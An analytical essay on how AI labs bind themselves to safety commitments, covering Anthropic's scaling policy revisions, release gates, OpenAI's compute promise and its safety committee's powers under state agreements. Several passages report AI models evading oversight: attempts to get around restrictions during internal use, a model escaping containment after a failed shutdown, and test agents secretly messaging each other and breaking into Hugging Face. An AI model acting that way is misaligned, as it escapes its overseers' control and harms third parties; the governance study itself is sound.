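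Exactly how close is disputed. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR saw the unredacted version and calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

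On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had published a safety assessment that concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. Both statements can be true because the policy lets the company act on expected as well as observed progress. This is sensible, since the research behind faster progress is finished by the time that progress shows up in test scores.

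However, forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The company also did not say what would follow, beyond saying that it was evaluating the implications and would report further. Once the threshold is crossed, the policy calls for ambitious research into security, central records of all critical development work, systematic checks of Claude's behaviour and outside review of the findings. It does not require Anthropic to stop development unless one of the two competitor situations also applies.

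### Public goals, Risk Reports and outside review

Version 3.0 replaced part of what it removed with public goals. Anthropic must now keep a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of dated goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company says it will openly grade its progress on these goals, but it does not treat them as hard commitments. It has promised to try not to weaken goals simply because it cannot meet them.

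Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company met a goal to build an internal method that finds holes in its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as the outsiders in its reward programme. The company compared an automated system with the programmes it ran between April and September. Another goal is to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Anthropic sets the goals and judges whether it has met them, so it can choose goals it expects to reach.

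*Risk Reports* are more demanding. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish an account of what its models can do, which safeguards it has, how much risk remains and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If it falls short of its own recommendations for the industry, it must discuss the gap. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead.

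The one important exception is when a major part of Anthropic's argument for going ahead is that other companies' models already pose similar dangers. In that case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report. This gives the trust a veto when competition is most likely to weaken the company's caution. But the executives write the report, and they could avoid the requirement by relying mainly on other arguments.

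Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions themselves. The trust can also ask for a review at any time and must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic. They see almost everything and may publish what they like, apart from confidential details. But they cannot delay a release, and the company may make its decision before they finish.

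METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the first report, from February 2026, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. For a larger study later that year, METR had about 11 weeks to examine internal data and interview employees. It found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speed-up came from AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

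Readers could not check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the removals and lists the kinds of evidence METR could not discuss. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement, which is still better than having only Anthropic's. METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

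### Who can change the policy

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can object but cannot block an amendment, although it elects most of the directors who vote on it. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary on version 2.0, quotes the same procedure, so it has been in place since at least October 2024. Anthropic must publish each new version and a list of the changes by the day the version takes effect, but it does not have to give advance notice.

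Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. On 2 December 2026 it still listed version 3.4, of 8 July, as the latest. Some changes loosened the rules and others tightened them. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust its powers over outside review. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public report, but it also allowed the company to limit the fully unredacted version to as few as 200 employees, where previously all staff with ordinary clearance were entitled to read it.

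A lab that amends a rule this way before departing from it has not broken it, so there is no breach to catch and pF drops out of the condition K + pF > G − H. That leaves only K, the override cost, which here consists of a board vote and any anger the new version provokes. In the earlier example, the lab stood to gain 3 by going ahead and a promise on its website had a K of 0.5, so the lab would amend the promise and release the model.

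Nobody can say exactly how much version 3.0 harmed Anthropic. The company lost some goodwill among people who work on AI safety, but nine months later it completed its record share offering. Investors may have had many reasons to buy, and some may have welcomed the change. Giving up the promise at least did not prevent the company from raising the capital it needed.

Some parts of Anthropic's policy make a secret breach riskier by raising p, the chance of discovery. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, the board receives quarterly updates on their reports, and an outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures. These measures do little to prevent Anthropic from openly amending the policy.

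### Was it a broken commitment?

Some critics call version 3.0 a broken promise. Anthropic had told employees, customers and legislators that it would not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and it gave up that promise as it neared the hardest thresholds. On this view, the change is an example of the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described.

In its defence, Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, followed its own amendment procedure and explained its reasons openly. It also made the change before reaching the levels where it expected to be unable to comply. So it withdrew the promise rather than secretly violating it, which matters for judging the company's honesty but does little to help anyone who relied on the promise.

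GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, took a middle view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Its researchers welcomed the Roadmap and the Risk Reports as gains in transparency, but noted that both still rely largely on self-reporting. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. On balance, they preferred honesty about a company's constraints to commitments it would not follow, and they thought the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the changes and how its competitors responded.

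GovAI's preference is persuasive if the old promise was going to fail anyway, because outsiders who rely on a false promise do not prepare for its failure. But a promise can also influence a decision before it fails. Some executives who would have to abandon a rule publicly and explain why will decide that waiting is easier. A rule that permits them to go ahead does not require that explanation.

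In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz no longer takes such documents literally. He expects any frontier lab to change a threshold, or find another way around it, if its model technically crosses the threshold in a way that seems harmless. He also expects a lab to act cautiously if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He would prefer labs to honour thresholds even when they think a crossing should not count.

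### The stopping clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, has the plainest stopping rule of the three. It defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A "Critical" model, which could open up entirely new routes to severe harm, also needs them during development, and OpenAI is to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

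The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger in the world has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also stay more protective than the other developer.

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" needs a review of the argument for its safety before an external launch. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, the review also covers large-scale use inside the company. The commitment on training is weaker. The first version, from May 2024, said only that a response might involve putting further development on hold. The company also notes that its safeguards do much less good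 unless the rest of the field adopts similar ones.

All three companies make some allowance for their rivals. OpenAI starts with a rule to stop and may relax it after a rival's release. Anthropic promises to delay only if it is well ahead or if its rivals are careful too. Google DeepMind leaves itself the most discretion over training. OpenAI's wording is the closest to a hard constraint, but OpenAI can change it.

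### How companies kept an earlier set of promises

Evidence on whether AI companies keep voluntary promises comes from commitments they made to the White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more followed that September, and Apple joined in 2024. Their promises included testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased model weights.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies against detailed criteria based on the eight commitments, using public evidence. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

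A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because the researchers could count only what companies had made public, and firms have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Some of the companies were also much less involved with frontier models than others. Wang, Huang and colleagues recommended that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify. Since then California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks.

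## Defaults that stop work unless someone approves it

A capability threshold restrains a lab only once someone decides that a model has crossed it. Often the launch date arrives before anyone has decided, because the test results are ambiguous or two teams disagree about what they mean. The default then determines whether the launch goes ahead.

Suppose a lab plans 100 releases over several years, counting small updates as well as new models. Reviewers settle 70 of them by the deadline. Of the 30 still unresolved, 3 are unsafe, but nobody knows which.

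| What happens to the 30 unresolved releases | Unsafe models released | Safe models delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Release by default | 3 | 0 |
| Hold by default | 0 | 27 |
| Hold by default, but managers waive the rule for a random 20 | 2 on average | 9 on average |

Holding delays 27 safe models to stop three unsafe ones. If each delay costs $50 million, the delays cost $1.35 billion in total. If each unsafe release would do $2 billion of harm, holding prevents $6 billion and is worth it for society. But if the lab bears only a tenth of the harm, holding saves the lab $600 million and costs it $1.35 billion. The lab would then rather release by default, so it matters who sets the default and who can change it.

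The default also affects how many cases stay unresolved. If a model can be released unless reviewers object, a team that wants to launch has no reason to hurry them and may gain by leaving hard questions open. When release requires approval, the same team wants answers and will lend people and computers to get them. If that cut the unresolved cases from 30 to 10, with the same proportion of safe and unsafe models, the lab would hold back only nine safe models and one unsafe one.

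A default takes away nobody's authority, since the chief executive could still approve all 30 releases. But it makes the restraint harder to override, because a named person must now deliberately approve each release and would have to explain that decision if the model did harm.

### Release gates and named sign-offs

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the Responsible Scaling Officer signs off on models, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, and makes judgement calls about what the policy means. This makes waivers hard to detect, because if the officer interprets a rule generously, the model passes without a formal waiver to record.

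Anthropic records some departures from its own practice. Each Risk Report must describe noteworthy cases in which the company's safeguards differed, even temporarily, from those in the previous report, and how this affected the level of risk. It must also discuss whether important internal deployment decisions since the previous report still seem reasonable. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. But all of these records can appear after the model is in use, and Anthropic decides which departures are noteworthy.

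A sign-off also depends on whether the reviewer can refuse without being penalized. If the head of product manages the reviewer, sets their pay and wants the launch, the reviewer will approve many of the 30 unresolved cases. Anthropic's system for reporting breaches addresses a related problem. Staff can go to an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a complaint about the officer must also reach a board member. The sign-off itself has less protection, because the officer is an employee and usually shares the final decision with the chief executive, who is also responsible for revenue.

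### Safety cases and the burden of proof

In an ordinary review, a model goes ahead unless someone finds a good reason to stop it. A *safety case* reverses the burden of proof by requiring the developer to argue in writing, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use.

For example, a lab might claim that releasing a model will not make attacks on hospitals much more likely. It could argue that the model cannot carry out such an attack alone, that filters block requests for help, and that thieves are unlikely to get the weights. Each argument needs its own evidence, such as test results or a security audit. A reviewer can then challenge the weakest argument, and the lab has to fix it before releasing the model.

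British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and they have since spread to healthcare, high-rise buildings and machine learning in cars. Engineers in these fields often draw a safety case's argument as a diagram, assess how confident they are in it, and update it throughout the system's life. These updates are important for AI because a lab may give a model new tools or retrain it a month after the review.

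*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that a few developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use safety cases, but only for particular risks. Some researchers want a broader case showing that the chance of a catastrophe stays below an agreed level for as long as the model is in use. But the methods are immature, and it is an open question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes this quickly.

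Anthropic's earlier policy required an "affirmative case" once a model crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The company had to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. The current policy calls for "a strong argument" at every threshold, but as part of its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. Until they do, a lab can waive the requirement by accepting a weak argument from its own staff and recording the safety case as complete.

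Some developers have hardly begun to set up these defaults. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 10% for proof that its safeguards were sufficient, because the company accepted that it needed this proof before deployment but supplied none. The framework scored zero for outside verification.

Under pressure, managers can also shift the burden of proof back without changing the written rules, by asking for proof that a system is dangerous instead of proof that it is safe. Managers did this to their engineers before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A standard can also be too strict for anyone to meet. If the science does not yet support a convincing case that a powerful model is safe, the default could stop work indefinitely, and a lab facing that prospect will be tempted to lower the standard.

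### Two-person approval and permissions that expire

Some defaults apply to a single action rather than a whole release. In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans under which no employee would have permanent, highly privileged access to model weights. Anyone who needed the weights would have to confirm the request with a hardware device, give a reason and get approval. Access would be temporary and as narrow as possible. If the approver were away, the employee would have to wait. The request and approval would also create a record of the decision when it was made, so nobody would have to reconstruct it later.

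Two-person approval works only if the second person really checks. Two reviewers who each miss one bad request in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are independent, but still one in ten if the second always copies the first. Colleagues who approve each other's requests as a courtesy, or who answer to the same impatient manager, are closer to the second case.

A permission that expires applies the same idea over time. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, comes close. It requires the developer to fully reassess its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with exceptions if, for instance, a model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. With an expiring permission, the developer would also have to withdraw the model if nobody completed the review. Under such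 a rule, Anthropic would have needed a signed extension for its late tests in 2024 before the deadline passed.

An exemption with no expiry date can stay in force after everyone has forgotten it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how, between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. A setting intended for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access. When Anthropic searched the conversations afterwards, it found no clearly concerning misuse and judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk. But the discovery led the company to think it probably had other gaps of this kind.

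If the exemption had expired every 30 days, someone would have had to renew it about ten times, with a chance to notice the problem each time. They might still have missed the problem, because people who renew the same exemption every month soon stop reading it. Limiting the number of renewals, or requiring a more senior approver for each one, would make renewal harder to treat as routine. A list of all current exemptions would also help reviewers find the ones they need to question.

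### Gates before internal use

Engineers who use a new model before its release may give it access to internal systems, code and credentials. Anthropic used to allow this as soon as tests during training suggested that a version was ready. For Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, it added a 24-hour review before wider internal use. Only a small group of testers could use the first usable version while specialists in alignment, security and interpretability ran about a dozen checks. They compiled a single recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before allowing wider use.

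The testers found no evidence that the model was pursuing coherent goals of its own, so they recommended going ahead. Anthropic later acknowledged that the gate had missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only in monitored internal use. The 24-hour limit had encouraged testers to concentrate on the most blatant failures, and the small group couldn't reproduce the variety of work the model would be used for across the company.

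Rare behaviour is especially hard to catch in a day. In internal use, fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's responses included an attempt to get around restrictions. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a tester who examined 1,000 responses would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one attempt, and would need to examine about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Some of the most worrying failures appear only in long tasks.

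OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case with a model trained for long tasks. Limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, and it paused access. Both cases suggest that a lab should widen access in stages and be able to withdraw it quickly. METR's example framework takes this approach, with lighter tests before a model goes to new teams, gets new tools or runs significant internal operations. Each stage would reveal behaviour that the previous one was too small to show.

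### Stopping a training run automatically

Models can also do damage during training, when they practise tasks using code and other tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that examines a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. It passes suspicious activity to other automated systems, which look at the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a problem.

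OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause any activity that triggers one of the most serious alerts, unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But a run could continue for about an hour after the system first detects something, and the pause depends on people responding. If the teams judge the alert false, they can let the run continue, and OpenAI's description does not include how they record that judgement.

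In September 2026 an automatic shutdown at OpenAI failed, and someone had to stop the run by hand about two and a half hours later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

A lab can protect itself against broken switches by making the software stop training by default and continue only while it keeps receiving permission. A fault in the monitoring system would then end the run instead of leaving it unsupervised. However, every false stop leaves expensive chips idle, and if false stops are common, engineers will look for ways to bypass the system. The lab therefore needs to test how often the system stops harmless runs as well as whether it stops dangerous ones.

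### Reserved compute and OpenAI's 20% promise

Safety researchers need chips that product teams usually want too. Under an ordinary budget, the researchers have to request compute, and executives can refuse. If a lab reserves some chips for safety research, the researchers already have them, and anyone who wants to take them needs permission.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", which sounded as if the compute would be reserved for that work. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, a longtime researcher there, led the team.

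*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%, according to half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team. It got a much smaller share through OpenAI's normal budget, which executives reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, executives routinely refused. Tech Brew, relaying a New Yorker investigation, put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

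OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Most of his sources thought the shortage worsened after the attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever's influence, but one said it had existed from the start. Leike resigned in May 2024, saying the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI disbanded the team within a year of the promise.

The wording made the promise hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the compute in the final year. An executive could have given the team 1% in the first year and still claimed to be keeping the promise. The promise also covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's compute later quadrupled, the full 20% would be only 5% of the new total.

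The team did not have chips reserved by default. It had to ask for them, and if nobody acted, the team got no additional chips. A default reservation would have stated the number of chip-hours for each quarter and required a named executive to record any withdrawal. Someone outside the budget process would also have needed to see the accounts.

OpenAI has since tied some safety compute to the work that creates the risk. Its 2026 rules require monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in certain kinds of training and testing, and OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored. This is separate from the 20% it promised in 2023, and it goes to monitoring rather than open-ended research. Engineers cannot follow the rules without using this compute, so the monitoring team does not have to argue for it every quarter, although OpenAI can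 still change the rules.

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). It has not promised to maintain that share. If companies published such figures regularly, outsiders could notice a decline, although a company could raise its figure by counting more of its ordinary research as safety work.

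In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose checking how companies use their chips. Companies would log every job, including the type of work, the model and the hours used, and classify it as capability research or something else. Dean and Larsen warn that a basic version would not withstand companies trying hard to cheat, but they estimate that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6% even against such companies.

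In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes reserving 25% of compute for safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% figure comes from a loose comparison with what nuclear plants spend on safety. ptd thinks 25% would still be too little, but argues that a specific, achievable commitment would set a useful precedent.

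ptd's fixed percentage reserves compute before a lab knows which safety research will work, but *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) found that this may matter less than it seems. In Gan's economic model, a lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the fixed shares tested, committing early had little downside unless the safety work also advanced capabilities. Taking extra safety compute from customers, and spending more of it early, reduced the modelled chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% under pessimistic assumptions and from 25% to 14% under milder ones.

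Those percentages depend on assumptions about how much safety research achieves, which nobody can yet measure well. The exception also matters because some alignment techniques, such as training a model to follow instructions, make the model more useful as well as safer. A lab could fill its safety quota with such work and speed up the development it had promised to balance.

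## OpenAI's safety committee and its power to block a release

Until October 2025 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. Investors, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seats on the nonprofit's board and no vote on who ran the company. On paper, the directors were free to put safety ahead of profit and to dismiss a chief executive who refused to do so.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman. Altman and Brockman were the other two directors. The four gave the staff almost no further explanation.

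### Why the dismissal did not last

Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them, and nearly all the staff threatened to accept. Without that offer the threat would have been weaker, because hundreds of people would have had to find work elsewhere. The staff also stood to lose money, because Altman's dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Some investors considered suing the directors. After Altman's return, only one of the four directors who had voted against him remained on the board.

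The directors had the legal right to make the dismissal, and no court overturned it. But they could not make it last, because the engineers could leave and a partner could hire them. If the directors had held out, they might have kept legal control of a company with almost no employees.

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode for OpenAI. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and that the decision to remove him did not arise from concerns about product safety. The episode therefore does not show what would happen if a board blocked a dangerous model and explained why. Staff might accept a block more readily than Altman's removal, since they would keep their chief executive and could probably launch the model later.

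### The joint safety board with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft already had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review major new models before the public could use them. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that it had used GPT-4, then confirmed that small trials had included an early version and that the joint safety board had not reviewed them beforehand. According to Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, OpenAI's own directors learned of the missing approval only because an employee mentioned it to one of them in a hallway. Hagey also writes that Altman told the directors at a meeting that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen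 Toner, one of the directors who later dismissed him, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

The joint board was weak in practice because Microsoft could run the model on its own servers and start a test without the board's cooperation. A release gate works much better if the people who run the servers cannot switch a model on until the reviewers approve it.

### How the Safety and Security Committee gained its powers

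OpenAI's directors formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the month Jan Leike resigned from the superalignment team. OpenAI (2024) announced that the committee could only make recommendations to the full board and that Altman was a member. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an article from April 2025, lists five other employees among the original members, including the chief scientist and the head of security, so six of the nine people reviewing management's safety work were employees of the company.

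In September 2024, Altman left the committee and it gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches, Fortune (2024) reported. Its new chair was Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who had joined OpenAI's board a month earlier. The Decoder names the other members as Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

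Three months later OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left the nonprofit to run charitable projects, with no more say over the business than any other minority shareholder. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of lawyers, campaigners and former OpenAI staff, describes how the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they agreed not to object.

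OpenAI completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The Foundation received 26% of the company, while Microsoft held about 27% and staff and other investors held the rest. The Foundation also holds special Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors.

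### The California memorandum, clause by clause

The California Attorney General (2025) set out that state's conditions in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI.

Under Clause 8, the company's certificate of incorporation must require its board to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same rule applies to the committee. This is stricter than the balancing that a public benefit corporation normally does, and it excludes even the Foundation's own interest as a shareholder. But a director could still argue that a quick release serves the mission, because the revenue pays for safety research or because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. A court would struggle to establish that such an argument was a cover for profit.

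OpenAI's mission concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's latest tax filing described the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", omitting the word "safely", which had appeared in earlier filings. A tax filing cannot change the mission the directors must follow, because Clause 3 preserves that mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation.

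Under clause 9 of the memorandum, the committee stays within the Foundation and is to have "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, through a contract between the Foundation and the company. The word "approval" suggests an enforced default, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 describes something closer to a veto, in which management decides and the board can reverse the decision. The right must be "consistent with current practice", but outsiders cannot check what that practice was because OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's powers.

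Clause 10 requires the committee's chair to be a Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board. The chair can attend all of that board's meetings and receives the information its members regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security.

Clause 11 lets the committee require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even where the company's risk thresholds would permit release. The committee can therefore block a release even if management has used weak tests or rewritten the thresholds. It also oversees model development under clause 9, but no clause expressly lets it stop a training run or the internal use of a model.

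Clause 24 sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and under clause 27 the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. OpenAI therefore cannot abandon these commitments on its own. Some parts of the arrangement, however, are much easier to change than others.

| Change OpenAI might want | Who decides | What the California attorney general receives |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the contract behind the committee's approval right | The Foundation and the company | A prompt copy of any material amendment |
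| Materially change the committee's authority | The Foundation | Advance notice, with no minimum period (clause 11) |
| Change the company's mission or materially reduce the Class N rights | The company, with the Foundation's written approval | 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents (clause 19) |
| End the memorandum | OpenAI and the attorney general together | The power to refuse |

The committee's authority is less secure than the Foundation's right to appoint directors. One day's notice might satisfy clause 11. Larger changes require 21 days' notice, and the period starts only once the notice contains all the material facts, but that is still short compared with the two-year delay Kydland and Prescott proposed for new policy rules. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine these larger changes and could then go to court, but clause 19 does not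 let the attorney general refuse them.

### What Delaware added

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so it also needed that state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, not to object. Her conditions closely match California's, including the power to halt a release and the rule on considering only the mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes her as the legal representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity".

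OpenAI must also give Delaware advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. That covers more than California's list of changes requiring 21 days' notice, and would probably include an attempt to drop the rule that directors consider only the mission. Having two states involved also makes the arrangement harder to undo, because Delaware's conditions would remain even if a future California attorney general agreed to end the memorandum.

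### Who sits on the committee now

Paul Christiano became the committee's fifth member in September 2026, joining the four named in 2024. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He brings technical knowledge that a former general or a corporate lawyer would not be expected to have. In his government post, he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

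The OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano as a director of the Foundation and a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards. The difference matters because OpenAI had until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only the Foundation. His appointment meets Delaware's condition, which is for two such directors, including the chair. California's clause 14 refers to "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit. If "current" means already on the board in October 2025, an existing director would also have to leave the company's board.

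Three of the committee's members, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, sit on both boards, so directors with duties to the company would still have a majority in a committee vote. Delegating the decision to the committee works only if its priorities differ from management's, which is less likely when most of its members also help run the company.

OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the shared directors as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". Shared directors do have an advantage, because they attend the company's board meetings and learn about its plans earlier than outsiders would. But Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says the Foundation's directors, who include Altman, largely defer to him. The memorandum also does not protect committee members from removal, and it names Kolter as chair only at the time of the restructuring.

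Shareholders can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, but those other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. At the shareholdings of October 2025, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would have required about 90% of everyone else's shares, including Microsoft's. Such a vote would not remove anyone from the committee, because its members hold their seats through the Foundation, but it could worry a director who serves on both boards.

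The Foundation's wealth creates another conflict. By September 2026 its stake was worth close to $200 billion. If blocking a release cut OpenAI's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion, ten times the minimum it planned to spend on its charitable work in a year. It also holds a warrant, a right to acquire more shares, which pays out if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed. It could also reward caution, since a disaster in the third year might make the warrant worthless in the fifteenth. Clause 8 bars committee members from considering any of this money, but nobody can check whether they consider it anyway.

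### What the committee learns from management

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had formally requested model delays twice, that its questions before a final review had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. The final reviews suggest that models wait for the committee in practice, which would make its review closer to an enforced default than the Preparedness Framework implies.

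But the testimony leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. Management would have little reason to resist a two-week delay that engineers already wanted. It would be much harder for the committee to block a finished model for six months while a rival took OpenAI's customers, and the lack of resistance so far does not show that it would succeed.

The committee also relies on management to brief it on safety evaluations, so it may never hear of a problem that staff overlook or fail to pass on. Kolter has the right to see what the company's directors see, but that does not help if they have not been told either. Toner has said that OpenAI's previous board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

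In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), agents in separate tests had been exchanging messages since May, and one OpenAI team had noticed the messages but not understood their significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". OpenAI then took a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face.

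The public does not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation, but this oversight began after the damage was done. The power to block releases is also limited because models can do harm during testing, as they did here. A committee that reviewed only finished models would have been too late to prevent the harm, even if fully informed.

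Full-time staff could look for problems that management missed. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

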